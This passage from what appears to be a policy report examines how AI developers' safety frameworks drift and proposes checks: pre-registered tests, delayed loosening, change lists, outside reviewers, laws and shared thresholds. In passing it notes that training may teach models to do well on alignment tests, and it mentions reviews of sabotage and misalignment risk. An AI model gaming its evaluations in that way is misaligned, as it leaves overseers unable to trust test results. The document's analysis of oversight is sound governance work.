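Staff may also find a way around such a rule. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) describes a bank that tried to prevent escalation by monitoring risky borrowers more closely and changing who handled their loans. The measures helped once a borrower was in a risky category, but lenders became reluctant to put borrowers there. Testers at an AI developer might similarly become reluctant to report that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so took the decision out of their hands.

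### Fixing the test before the result

Before testing a model, a developer can write down which tests it will run, how many retests it will allow, what margin it will apply and which results will count as crossing the threshold. This blocks selective rechecking and makes one-sided corrections harder, because staff choose their standards before they know which choice would help the model pass. In the earlier retesting example, committing to one test would have cut the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model from 49% to 20%.

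Medical researchers have tried something similar on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two (8%) did. Other changes could explain part of the fall, since the later researchers may have had less promising treatments to test. But the fall is what we would expect if some earlier researchers had chosen their main outcome after seeing the data.

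Registration works only if someone checks it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans. In 58 of them, the team found problems serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. Researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report, or added new ones without disclosing it. The journals published fewer than half of the letters.

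Committing to tests in advance can also lock in bad ones. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tests for autonomous AI, and staff replaced them with better ones before the policy allowed it. Developers can avoid this by putting tests in a plan for each model instead of in their framework.

The plan can stay secret, which is important for tests involving weapons. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and show the file to a reviewer later. Changing even one letter would produce a different code, so the reviewer could tell if the plan had been altered. Zhu used this simple, familiar technique for each framework file in the study.

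A developer could get around the plan by testing a model informally first, then writing a plan that the model will pass. Developers test early versions of a model during training, so their staff usually have some idea of the result beforehand. An outside evaluator could notice this with access to the early tests, but not from the finished plan alone.

### Delaying looser rules

A developer could apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet started training. Similarly, under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their own pay, but the change takes effect only after the next House election.

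The delay would make it harder to revise a threshold for the benefit of a particular model. Anthropic narrowed its standard for insiders days before the standard first applied, so under such a rule it would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the broader version. It would also have judged its July 2026 models by the April definition of the AI research threshold. It might have reached the same conclusion about those models, but critics would have had less reason to be suspicious of the timing.

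If the old threshold is wrong, a delay means a harmless model stays blocked, or keeps its expensive safeguards, until its successor arrives. That could be a serious loss for a company with several competitors. There is no similar reason to delay a stricter rule, which could apply at once.

Developers could evade the delay by giving a lightly modified model a new name, or by loosening a threshold early because they expect the next model to exceed it. The delay also doesn't limit the total change. If a developer loosened its threshold by 10% for each new model, the threshold would be 61% above the original after five models.

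### Reporting the total change

Reviewers who compare each proposal only with the current version can lose sight of earlier revisions. Reporting the total change since the first version would prevent this. For a numerical threshold, the developer only has to print the original figure beside the new one. For a threshold in words, the developer could apply the original wording to each new model and publish whether the model would have passed. This comparison would also reveal changes that don't alter the text, such as an easier test or a baseline that moves with competitors' releases.

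There is little direct evidence that such a report would change a developer's decisions, but parts of one already exist. When Anthropic completes or meaningfully changes a goal on its safety roadmap, it archives the old text with the date it set the goal and the original deadline. One archived entry also records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success. A reader has to piece together the same history for one of Anthropic's thresholds from nine versions of the policy.

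Keeping old thresholds in use would take work. Some of the old tests are saturated, so every new model would exceed the original limit, and the developer would have to explain each time why this didn't matter. Critics could quote the result without the explanation. The developer could stop reporting on a threshold once it had published strong evidence that the threshold was wrong, but someone would have to judge that evidence. The developer could also interpret the original wording generously, which would make the total change look smaller than it was.

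### Listing every change

Developers' accounts of how their frameworks changed clearly identify only about a third of the material changes, and readers can't object to changes they don't know about. Zhu therefore proposes that laws requiring developers to publish their frameworks should also require them to list every material change. Readers need this list as well as any justification for the changes. Zhu judges that one developer already publishes such a list, though voluntarily and incompletely.

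A redline is an easy way to start, since ordinary software can produce one, but it works best for small edits. A list can also cover a complete rewrite, but someone has to match the old commitments with the new ones. That might take days for a long framework, which is still little work compared with testing a model.

Neither is reliable if a developer can replace a document without notice. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two readers could have downloaded documents with the same name but different contents. Developers could prevent this by giving every edit a new version number and keeping the old copies public.

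A developer could still bury one serious weakening in a list of a hundred trivial edits. Requiring developers to mark which commitments became weaker would help, though they and their critics may disagree about which ones did. The duty might encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since fewer specific commitments would mean fewer changes to list. It would also miss cases where a developer reinterprets a commitment without changing its wording.

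### Access for outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can challenge a weak justification before it becomes the starting point for the next one. The reviewer needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and the developer usually controls both.

METR's terms with Anthropic improved during 2026. For the October review of misalignment risks, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions. For the reviews published in November, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it, and METR used that right.

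This arrangement makes it harder for a developer to remove awkward evidence unnoticed, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence themselves. A reviewer can partly make up for this by assessing whether the redactions are justified. METR (2025) compared the full and public drafts of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria.

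In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. However, even a reviewer who takes no money may want to be invited back, and a developer can favour reviewers who have been lenient before.

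Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now has some power to stop a threshold from drifting. Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, and the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. But the Trust has no general veto over changes to the policy, since the board only has to consult it. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

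Employees see more than most reviewers do. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that gave its employees more ways to report possible violations and an informal way to ask about them. This should help expose an open breach, but it is less useful against drift, because a developer can drift while following every rule in force.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about audits too early. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. Developers don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Developers do report alignment test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

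If Cotra is right, an audit could replace the developer's private judgement with the auditor's, and outsiders could not check either. Cotra would prefer developers to make the evidence public. Anthropic replies that some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it gives evaluators private access instead. Both arguments have force, but developers could at least publish the evidence that would help neither group.

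### Laws and public commitments

California, the European Union and the White House have each introduced rules or agreements that affect how developers revise their frameworks.

| | Who it covers | What it requires or promises | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models | A justification within 30 days of a material change | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
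| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter | A changelog, and access to the update for the EU's AI Office within five business days | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Layered controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

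The law requires a large developer to comply with its published framework but lets the developer rewrite it. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a legal reason to weaken the commitment first. It must justify a material change within 30 days, but can release a model before then. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as Zhu points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs justifying. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote for the law, so the policy's more detailed promises may fall outside these duties.

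Still, the duty to justify changes creates a public record that critics can compare with later explanations. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless they are made in good faith.

Signatories to the European code agree to record how and why they change a framework, along with a version number and date. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, so it could add up the changes since the first version, though the code doesn't require it to. The public may learn less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

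President Trump and technology executives signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to voluntary standards, including independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) said the accord called for layered controls, internal monitoring and board oversight, and left room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and described one term as "police yourselves".

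An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls can catch an open breach but would pass a company that has drifted. The accord would help with drift only if its standards included something a company couldn't revise alone, such as a threshold or a rule for changing one.

### Thresholds shared by all developers

If several developers have to meet the same minimum threshold, none of them can loosen it alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes such a minimum and a common way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. At present, they can also drop a category of risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off setting a threshold for them, and version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one.

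For each way of carrying out an attack, the proposal estimates yearly harm as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The method then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. This gives companies a common unit, but only if they also agree on the inputs. A developer that lowered each of the three figures by 10% would cut its estimate for that type of attack by 27%. The paper tried to apply the method to biological weapons but found too little evidence to support a number. For AI research, it proposes a threshold based on the observed pace of progress, which is easier to compare across companies.

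OpenAI has also called for shared limits. In September 2026 it asked governments to set common safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

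OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers could compare scores fairly easily if they all used the same text. But a model can become better at cyberattacks through new tools or further training without predicting text any better, so developers who limit only perplexity could miss dangerous progress.

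OpenAI's proposed limits could also drift. They would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, which is reasonable in principle, but someone would have to judge how much loosening each improvement justified. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

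Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation, and in November he outlined five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules to pace the most advanced development. A law would be harder for one company to change than its own policy. But companies can lobby to weaken a law, and if a shared threshold drifted, it would affect every developer at once.

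### Would stricter rules backfire?

Strict rules can encourage people to avoid the finding that triggers them, as the bank's lenders did. Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule led to rushed tests, and the company later considered defining its highest safeguards in a way that it could easily meet. When it declared in November 2026 that its AI research threshold had been met, little followed automatically. It might have been slower to declare this if it then had to stop training.

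A developer can reduce this problem by responding in steps. A borderline result could trigger an outside review and temporary safeguards, while a pause would require stronger evidence. Testers would then have less reason to avoid reporting borderline results. Anthropic took a similar step when it applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without reaching a final verdict. However, more steps create more thresholds to interpret, and a developer could stay at the mildest step for too long.

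The other common objection is that strict rules bind only careful developers. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". The main argument for competitor clauses is that such a pause might not make anyone safer if a rival without a similar rule takes the lead. Shared thresholds would answer this objection, but only if they covered every developer able to build such models, including those in other countries.

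The objection is much weaker against rules on how to revise a framework. Listing changes, keeping old versions and reporting the total change don't require a developer to slow down. They may embarrass the developer, and a detailed account of test results could help competitors, but a developer can adopt most of these rules alone without falling behind.

A developer that fears being the only one to stop could also allow itself temporary exceptions. It would leave its threshold unchanged, announce that a competitor had led it to exceed the threshold, and set an end date. Outsiders could then see how far the developer had gone past its original threshold, which is harder once the threshold has been rewritten. Exceptions can become routine, as NASA's waivers for the O-rings did, so the developer could require an outside body to approve any extension.
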